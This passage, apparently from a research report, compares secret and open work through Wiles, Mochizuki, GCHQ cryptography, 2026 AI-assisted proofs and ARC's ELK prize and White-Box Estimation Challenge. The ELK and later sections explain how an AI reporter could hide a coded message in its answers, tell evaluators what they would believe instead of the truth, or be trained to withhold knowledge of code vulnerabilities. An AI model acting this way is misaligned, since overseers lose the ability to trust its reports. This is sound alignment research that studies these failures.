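Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993. Six referees divided up the manuscript, and in August one of them, Katz, found a gap he had missed during the course. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and the method he had adapted from Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach did not supply one in every case. He publicly acknowledged the problem in December but did not release the manuscript, although some mathematicians wanted to try to repair the proof themselves.

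In January 1994 Andrew Wiles brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. On 19 September Wiles saw that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would work, and that he could use what he had learned from his failed method to carry it out. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995 as a 109-page paper by Wiles and a 20-page paper by Wiles and Taylor.

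Wiles found nearly all of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem himself, but he needed referees to find the mistake and a collaborator while he repaired it. Secrecy may have helped him concentrate, but it also meant that only one other person tested the argument before the announcement. He relied on published work by Ribet, Kolyvagin, Flach and many others, and could not have begun if they had kept their results secret too.

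Checking a proof like this has since become much faster. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to formalize it in Lean. Claude started from the corrected version, however, so we cannot infer from this how quickly it would have found the gap.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University also worked alone for many years, but not in secret. He gave a progress report on his theory at a conference in Japan in 2010. In August 2012 he posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture on his website, in four papers totaling about 500 pages.

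The *abc* conjecture concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. The number *r* is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30. Here *c* is much larger than *r*, which is unusual. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.1, only finitely many such sums have *c* greater than *r* raised to that exponent.

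Mochizuki's papers used so much new terminology that specialists needed months just to learn it, and he declined invitations to lecture on them abroad. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. Their subsequent report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, objected to a step called Corollary 3.12. That step compares measurements made in many separate copies of the real number line, and the final inequality depends on the factors 1, 4, 9 and so on that appear between the copies. According to Scholze and Stix, these factors disappear once all the copies are matched up consistently, leaving an inequality with no content.

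Mochizuki replied that they had merged objects his theory must keep distinct, and had therefore refuted a simplified theory of their own. A journal published by his institute accepted the papers in 2020. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the review. A small group of mathematicians, many of them in Kyoto, accepts the proof, but most other number theorists do not. 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, still describes the dispute as unresolved.

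Whether Mochizuki proved the abc conjecture may soon matter less. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reports that Alpöge and a colleague have announced a proof of the conjecture, found with Claude. They have shared 41 Lean files but not yet the proofs. A correct proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

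This dispute arose because Mochizuki built a whole theory before anyone else had learned to use it. Secrecy can't explain it, because the papers have been public since 2012. Wiles's proof was also long and difficult, but he wrote it in terms his referees already knew, and they found the gap in about two months. A group of alignment theorists risks the same trouble as Mochizuki if it spends years developing its own definitions before outsiders try to apply them.

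### The same idea in secret and in public

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which wanted a cheaper way to distribute keys. In 1969 he realized that the recipient could take part in the encryption. The recipient could publish one piece of information that let anyone encrypt a message, and keep secret another that was needed to decrypt it. In an internal paper of January 1970, Ellis showed that such a system was possible in principle, but he had no practical method.

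Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. A colleague described Ellis's idea to him, and Cocks found a method in about half an hour. The recipient picks two primes, say 5 and 7, and publishes only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender computes 2³⁵ and takes the remainder after dividing by 35, which is 18. The recipient then computes 18¹¹ and takes the remainder after dividing by 35, which is the original 2. Anyone who knows the primes 5 and 7 can easily work out the exponent 11. Real systems use primes so large that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly recover them from the product.

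Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, looked for a flaw in Cocks's scheme in 1974. He found none, but the work led him to a way for two people to agree on a key over a public line.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the idea of public-key encryption along with the same kind of key agreement. They did not have a practical encryption method either. At MIT, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir proposed methods and Leonard Adleman kept breaking them, much like ARC's builder and breaker. By April 1977 they had one that Adleman could not break, and it is nearly the same as Cocks's.

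| | GCHQ | Public researchers |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Practical encryption | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Key agreement | Williamson, 1974–76 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Digital signatures | No known equivalent | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Use | None for many years | Products in the 1980s, web browsers in the 1990s |

The secret and public discoveries of public-key cryptography are close to a controlled comparison of the effects of secrecy, because the groups were equally small and found nearly the same mathematics. In both cases, someone shared an unfinished idea and people with different knowledge completed it. Gowers hoped for this benefit from sharing unfinished work, but at GCHQ only a few cleared colleagues could provide it. Ellis's idea waited almost four years for Cocks, while Diffie and Hellman's waited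 about five months for Rivest and his colleagues. The obvious explanation is that the public idea had a larger audience, though one pair of delays proves little.

The groups differed far more in what they did next. GCHQ judged the methods too demanding for the computers of the time, told its American counterpart about them, and kept them secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The public researchers added digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman patented their method and founded a company. They also offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit number, and about 600 volunteers decoded it in 1994. Ellis told Diffie that the public researchers had done much more with the idea than GCHQ.

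Secrecy was one cause among several. GCHQ wanted to distribute government keys, while the public researchers had banks and businesses in mind, and by the 1980s computers were much cheaper. But publication also exposed ciphers to more attackers than GCHQ could provide. People come to trust a cipher, like an ELK strategy, only after many able attackers have failed to break it, though a single successful attack is enough to show that it is insecure.

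### Three results from AI companies

Between October and December 2026, closed groups at two AI companies settled three famous problems using models that the companies had built.

*The Unique Games Conjecture.* OpenAI began training an internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a paper dated 23 September.

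In a unique game, each variable takes one of several colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard once a few rules must fail. Under his conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard (roughly, at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly) to tell a game where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can.

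OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model as an "internal frontier model" and says the company consulted an independent advisory group about how to release the results. Gowers is a member of the group. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

The Unique Games proof came with Lean code, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, but she also recognized a completely new construction in it.

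Alpöge had quietly planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had studied every tool he might need. He dates the first ingredient of the proof to 6 October and the completed proof to 15 November. He directed the early stages, taking two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and finding a more general setting in which to combine them. Near the end, Claude went well beyond what he could follow.

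Alpöge announced the result on 20 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that he released only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said that he had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership and that there was "a constraint to respect", which he did not specify. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math* (2026) shows executives at a ceremony for the company's stock market listing the day before the announcement. Alpöge rejected any cynical reading of the timing.

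Two spaces can match continuously without matching smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture said that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that "OpenAI" is the only author named on the papers.

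杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that OpenAI had not run the Lean checks when it added the files to its public repository. A separate public build soon ran them and, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), accepted the proof that a counterexample exists. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claims, such as that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and it proves the main result by a different method from the lead paper's.

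OpenAI found the lead paper's argument in private, using "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison and two colleagues had defined in published work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, has responded by opening a public project to formalize that argument too, and invites people to use their own AI systems on it. Members of the public may now finish checking the argument.

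### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released 175,187 files that prove five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Nobody could read all of them, so people checked separately for each way the proofs might be wrong.

| Possible problem | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is wrong | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition | Correct |
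| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Software listed every axiom it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The code has changed a definition | Two programs compared the theorem with a file that uses only Mathlib | Exact match |
| A bug in Lean's kernel hides an error | Independently written checkers examined every step | Accepted |
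| Lean's logic is itself faulty | Checkers that provably cannot accept a false proof examined it | Accepted |
| The files contain malicious code | Checkers ran on exported data that could not execute | Accepted |

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certificate on 21 November. Sutherland recorded that two older checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, and that another reached its step limit on five files but accepted them once he raised the limit.

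The checkers that provably reject false proofs were only a few months old. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models had found many bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, and that people feared an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen any AI do this unprompted, but built a checker called con-leche in response to the concern. It took just over three minutes to check the Riemann proof on Sutherland's machine.

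Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and published the scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) so that others could do the same. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers had accepted this version by the next day.

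Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but its draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Hardly anyone could yet explain why the theorem is true, although the public check was a very reliable test of whether it is.

### When access to a model is scarce

These results provide little evidence about the best team size. A head count for the October results might include only the person who wrote the prompt or everyone who built the model. OpenAI's mathematicians were surprised by how fast the new model progressed, so most of the gain probably came from the model rather than from a change in how they organized themselves.

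On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later that day, with a slightly weaker bound. If two companies can reach the same theorem separately, who works on a problem may not matter much. But the timing may not be a coincidence, since OpenAI might have had its proof for some time and published it only because Anthropic had.

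The Riemann proof suggests that expertise still mattered on at least one very hard problem. Torres summarizes Quanta's reporting, which contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Few people had both Alpöge's deep knowledge of number theory and a job at the company that makes the model. His success doesn't show whether he did better than a thousand number theorists would have with the same model, because they did not get the chance.

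When a small private group has sole access to a new AI model, its discoveries do not show that small or secret teams work better. An observatory that allowed only its own staff to use a new telescope would also make most of the new discoveries. To test the effect of team size or secrecy, a company would have to give the same model and computing budget to several groups organized differently. People using publicly available models had already solved some of Erdős's less studied problems, so private groups have no monopoly on this kind of work once others can use the tools.

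Competition also gives companies a reason to keep unfinished work private. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI released its solution in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the two mathematicians announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. Neither group could build on the other's partial results while they were racing.

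### Private attempts that failed

Survivorship bias affects all these cases, as well as those of Zhang and Maynard, though not equally. If Wiles had given up on 18 September 1994, the day before he found how to repair his proof, people might now cite him as a warning against working alone.

Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, was a private attempt from 2026. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Without Alpöge's proof, hardly anyone would have known about the draft. According to Torres, several readers used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

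The AI companies' results also need to include the number of problems attempted. If OpenAI's model solved 400 out of 500, a mathematician should expect a lot from it on the next one. The list of 400 would look just as impressive if the model had attempted 50,000, even though the typical attempt would fail.

The comparison between GCHQ and the public cryptographers is less affected by this bias, because it concerns what each group did with an idea both had already found. Even so, historians can make the comparison only because outsiders rediscovered the method and GCHQ later released its papers. Any discovery by an agency or company that nobody outside has repeated is missing from this record.

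## The 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge and other contests judged by experts

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders to work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. No program could score the entries, so ARC's researchers judged them by hand.

### What an entry had to do

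The Alignment Research Center (ARC) required entrants to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had described so far, but not to solve ELK. Any such proposal earned $5,000. A proposal could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to find a counterexample. ARC made awards at its own discretion and admitted that its published rules were not fully precise.

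The breaker could assume nine unfavourable features of the world at once. For example, the breaker could assume that the predictor and people understand the world in such different terms that translating between them takes an enormous amount of computation. The breaker could also assume that people's picture of the world is so much simpler than the predictor's that simulating a person is easy, and that a thief can tamper with the sensors so thoroughly that no later action would reveal it.

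Under these assumptions, the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, so a trainer who favours simple or fast reporters gets the simulator. Entrants had to find another property that the translator has and the simulator lacks.

The contest allowed more sharing than most. ARC offered comments on rough outlines and encouraged people to ask "dumb questions" in public. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might post the idea, credit the people who sent it and add a counterexample. Later entrants therefore knew more, but their proposals had to handle every counterexample already posted.

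ARC also paid $11,000 for four proposals made before the contest. One of the four winners estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing credit, averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. Viteri adds nothing if he arrives first and half the value if he arrives second, so his share is a quarter. The winner suggested that ARC pay Viteri a quarter of the prize. People who share unfinished ideas usually have to rely on others to offer them a share like this.

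### Who won

The first round covered proposals submitted before 14 January. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of those people, although its list has only seven different names. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

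The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won a $50,000 prize.

That is about $1,400 per proposal, so an average entrant who spent a 40-hour week on one could expect roughly $35 an hour. ARC also paid for any proposal that met its standard, regardless of how other entrants did, so a large number of entrants discouraged effort less than it does in the standard contest model.

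If the final totals include the first round, ARC paid about $2,300 per proposal in that round and $1,200 afterwards. Later proposals may have been weaker, or the longer list of counterexamples may have ruled out more of them. The judges may also have become stricter, since ARC says its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### Reporters that help a second AI

The most popular strategy was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI. Of the 29 names or teams that ARC lists by type of proposal, 16 are under this strategy.

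A human simulator gives only answers that the video already suggests, while a direct translator also reports things the video doesn't show, such as a diamond in a robber's pack. The translator's answers should therefore be more useful to a second AI that has to guess the predictor's internal state from them, and training could reward the reporter for how much its answers help.

ARC's first counterexample is *steganography*, or hidden coding. Suppose a reporter has four ways of saying that the diamond is safe. Its choice among them can carry two bits about the predictor's state, so 100 answers can carry 200 bits. The second AI learns the code and does its job well, while people read 100 reassuring messages that may be false. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, and it gave proposals that failed in this way only an honourable mention.

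Better proposals allowed only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and required the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter can still hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot settle. Suppose there are 20 independent questions about things in the vault that no camera shows, and the true answer to each is "yes" 5% of the time. An honest answer carries only about 0.29 bits on average, because it is nearly always "no", while a coded answer can carry a full bit. Over all 20 questions, a dishonest reporter can pass on 20 bits, while an honest one passes on fewer than 6 on average.

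Consistency checks make this harder, because the reporter has to construct a whole consistent world. ARC's harder counterexample assumes that the reporter can do so with little computation, for instance by using details on which nothing else depends, such as, in ARC's extreme example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes. The winners had forced the breaker to imagine a less convenient world, although they had not found a safe strategy.

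### Reporters whose answers change smoothly

Marks is the only person listed under the heading of *continuity*. In a hypothetical case, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt, it takes about two milliseconds and happens entirely between two frames.

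The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened in both. The human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", because only the tenth attempt fools people. Trainers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

This works only if a small change in the predictor's state corresponds to a small change in the world. A predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answer would have to change abruptly. The correspondence might well be smoother in a predictor that simulates the world.

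Trainers could try to make the predictor use a smoother representation, but the world itself can change abruptly. A ball with slightly more momentum may roll over the top of a hill instead of back down. ARC did not receive or find a definition of continuity under which the translator was smoother than the simulator.

### Reporters that read less of the predictor

Another group of entrants wanted to penalize a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state. To say whether the diamond is on its pedestal, a translator may need only the few variables that describe that spot, while a simulator needs enough information to work out what the whole video looks like. The entrants proposed several ways to use this difference, and ARC objected to each.

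| What the reporter may read | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Any variables it chooses, with a penalty for each | Sometimes fewer variables settle what people will believe than what is true |
| A small fixed set for each question | The predictor may store facts in unpredictable places, so no fixed set contains the answer |
| A random sample | If the simulator needs far fewer variables, almost any sample that is enough for the translator is also enough for the simulator |

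The first of these objections is clearest when the robber has put up a screen showing a diamond. The image determines what people will believe, but the diamond's actual location may depend on everything the robber did afterwards. A reporter penalized for each variable it uses would answer questions about the location by simulating what people would believe, though it might answer other questions honestly.

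This objection was also hard to score. The Alignment Research Center's original report had already used a counterexample with the same structure against a slightly different strategy, and the center admits it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether a proposal that failed in this way had met a new counterexample. The judges didn't have to decide for most proposals, because these had other parts that took more work to defeat.

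ARC was less certain of some of its other objections. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant called P, suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions about the world but not to work out what people would believe. ARC replied that the best compression might involve simulating a person, but it was not sure this was computationally feasible, and it conceded that the proposal seemed to make it harder for a bad reporter to work.

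### How much was new

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, which says several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected.

More than half the listed winners fell under one heading, so the 197 proposals were worth far fewer than 197 independent attempts. This is the duplication problem described earlier in the simple model of parallel search. The rules probably added to the convergence, since ARC had told entrants that it suspected better data alone would not be enough and that it would hold strategies based on behaviour to a higher standard.

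The overlap is also mildly reassuring, because if two groups search independently and find mostly the same ideas, probably few easy ideas are left. The inference is weak here because the second group had studied the first group's notes. Both groups would also have missed any approach that ARC's way of stating the problem tends to hide.

ARC judged novelty against its own unpublished thinking, which no outsider could check. It admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and "no doubt" plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct. It warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

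### Recruits and a shared vocabulary

ARC had said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Some winners went on to do related work. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, later joined ARC.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites three later papers co-written by ELK winners. Marks helped train language models to explain the internal activity of other models, which is close to what a reporter does. Nate Thomas worked on a test for detecting when an AI has tampered with measurements people rely on. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong wrote about *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Jermyn and Schiefer co-wrote a 2024 study of deceptive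 behaviour that survives safety training.

It is hard to say how much of this work the contest caused. Krakovna and several other winners were already established researchers, and nobody has compared the winners with similar people who did not enter. The contest may have done more for newcomers who won nothing, but they are much harder to trace.

ELK also became a common reference point. *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which announced another contest, lists "generating good and novel ideas for ELK proposals" as an example of a task that would help with the hardest parts of alignment. Researchers still use the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator". The 2021 report deserves most of the credit for this vocabulary, but the prize gave many people a reason to learn it.

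### Prizes with looser and tighter questions

The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 and 2018 rewarded good recent work on any part of alignment, rather than answers to a particular problem. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from Paul Christiano. The first of its four rounds drew more than 40 entries and paid $15,000, while the last drew 10 and paid $20,000.

Its winners have lasted rather well. They include Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways in which a measure can fail once people optimize for it, Alexander Turner's work on penalizing an AI's side effects, and *Embedded Agency*, an account by Abram Demski and Garrabrant of agents that are part of the world they reason about. But Demski and Garrabrant already did this work full time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the prize mostly rewarded research that would have existed without it. (Demski later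 won an ELK prize too.)

The Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 covered two problems, goal misgeneralization and how to build an AI system that does not resist being shut down. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won with an entry on shutdown. He later published theorems about why the problem is hard and a proposal for training agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner or later. Contest organizers hope for results like this, in which an entrant brings knowledge from another discipline, in this case decision theory. The shutdown problem was also already stated precisely enough to prove theorems about, unlike ELK in 2022.

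### How well researchers can judge proposals

ARC did not report whether a second panel would have chosen the same winners. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much experts agree about alignment proposals. It tests whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher prefers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical projects, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, which had discussed the proposal separately.

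| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Discussion helped only when researchers were confident, and the last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

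Judges who often disagree can still have some ability to identify the better proposal. If one of two proposals is better and each of two judges independently picks it with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 53% then corresponds to judges who are each right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% corresponds to 80%. But the judges' errors may not be independent, and judges who share a mistaken belief agree more often without being more accurate.

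Haste explains some of the disagreement. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the text. But more reading time would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

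ARC's task was probably easier in one way, because judging whether a known counterexample defeats a strategy is a narrower task than judging which of two projects is more promising. But ARC also had to judge how promising and original each entry was to set its prize between $5,000 and $50,000, and the results from TASTE are a fairer guide to that part of the judging.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with a clear preference. They estimate that human researchers would match the labels on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%. This is barely better than chance, since guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Models often gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and on pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near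 chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models had no chance to discuss the proposals with anyone. A co-author of *TASTE* agreed, in reply to a reader of the LessWrong version, that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Even so, a sponsor could not yet rely on a model alone to judge a contest like ARC's.

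Models do far better on questions that an experiment can answer. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design a series of experiments on fixed machine learning problems and scored the models by the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The shortage of good judgement, human or artificial, mainly affects questions whose answers nobody can score.

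### A proof that correct feedback is not enough

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is still unsolved, but in June 2026 Friedl and colleagues defined the problem formally and proved a limit on what training can guarantee.

They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An AI system observes some of the variables and answers questions about others. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value most probable according to the system's own model of the world. An evaluator, who also observes only some of the variables, rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

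If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, then any system that performs perfectly must learn to repeat those mistakes, so it is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues had made much the same point in 2021. The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. It has three conditions:

- The evaluator is right in every training situation.
- There is some situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.
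- For all the developers know, training could produce any system that performs perfectly in the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of what the system itself believes.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 pieces of code as working or faulty, and a company trains an AI system on the labels. The system's goal could be to label code according to whether it works, or to give the label the engineer would give. Both goals produce the same 1,000 labels, so a system with the second goal gets a perfect score in training. If training can produce any system with a perfect score, it can produce this one. The system will then label faulty code as working when the bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. The general proof likewise uses two goals that reward the same behaviour throughout training but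 different behaviour in some other situation.

The theorem shows that the developers cannot rule out a dishonest system, not that one is likely. The result depends almost entirely on the third condition, which developers would not meet if they knew that their method favoured direct translators. The ELK entrants were trying to supply this kind of preference, by rewarding continuity or limiting what a reporter reads. The theorem does not rule out those strategies, and it shows why developers need something like them even with perfect labels. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a system's internal workings to future research.

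They also assume that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, whereas ARC's counterexamples start from a mismatch between the two. This assumption matters less for an impossibility result than it would for a solution, because a strategy that is supposed to work in every case must also work in the easy ones. It matters more for the definition of "honest" because, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question concerns something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world. Their definition is therefore precise for the simpler cases but leaves open the ones that made "knows" hard to define.

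### Models trained to hide what they know

Experimenters avoid the problem of missing labels by training a model to conceal something they already know, which lets them score any method of extracting it. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarizes an early example from 2023, in which Alex Mallen and his colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could often recover the right answer anyway.

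Such tests are useful only if the knowledge is hard to extract but still there. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that withholds its knowledge of vulnerabilities in code. Every extraction method its developers tried failed, although the model's written reasoning contained evidence of the withheld solutions. The developers have released the model and its training data, so anyone can now try to find a method that works.

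The developers taught this model to hide particular facts, so a stranger's method can be tested by whether it recovers them. This makes part of ELK much more suitable for a crowd. But a method that finds these facts might miss knowledge that a model acquired without anyone intending it.

Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed training a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would generalize to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly trains a language model on several levels of oversight, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator.

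ARC objected in 2022 that such a model might learn how its training data was produced. If users then asked for a better evaluator than any in the data, they would be describing something that process could never have produced, and the model might behave badly. This is a worst-case objection, and the method could still make models more honest in practice. But on questions they cannot answer themselves, users would need a way to tell whether the model was reporting the truth or imitating a slightly more careful human.

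## The 2026 contest on predicting neural networks from their weights

ARC's researchers had to judge every entry to the ELK prize by hand. In 2026 they announced a contest that a program could score, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which they ran with the contest company AIcrowd. Entrants received the weights of a random neural network and had to estimate its average output within a computing budget.

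ARC eventually wants to be able to tell whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Because such a system might behave well on any test it recognized, ARC's researchers hope to answer the question from the system's weights, starting with random networks and then adapting their methods to each step of training.

### Calculating an average instead of sampling it

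The networks are *multilayer perceptrons*, which *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) defines as a series of layers that each multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. In the contest, each layer then replaces any negative result with zero. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

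Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. A mechanistic estimate uses the weights instead. Suppose a neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

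Later layers are harder, because their inputs are neither normal nor independent. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a summary of the numbers from layer to layer. The summary includes their averages, how they vary together and, in versions that need more computation, how lopsided their distribution is. Anything the summary leaves out causes errors, which can build up in a deep network.

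AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the score for each network as

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. Lower scores are better. The 0.5 comes from an early version of the rules, and participants' scores in Phases 1 and 2 imply that the organizers later used 0.1. With an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷, an entry that used half its budget would score 1 × 10⁻⁷ under either version. If it used only a tenth, it would still score 1 × 10⁻⁷ with the old minimum, but 2 × 10⁻⁸ with the new one.

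Under this formula, drawing more random samples does not improve the score above the minimum, because doubling the number of samples halves the expected squared error but also doubles the computation. To improve their scores, entrants who used sampling had to choose better inputs or reduce the computation in each run.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
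|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

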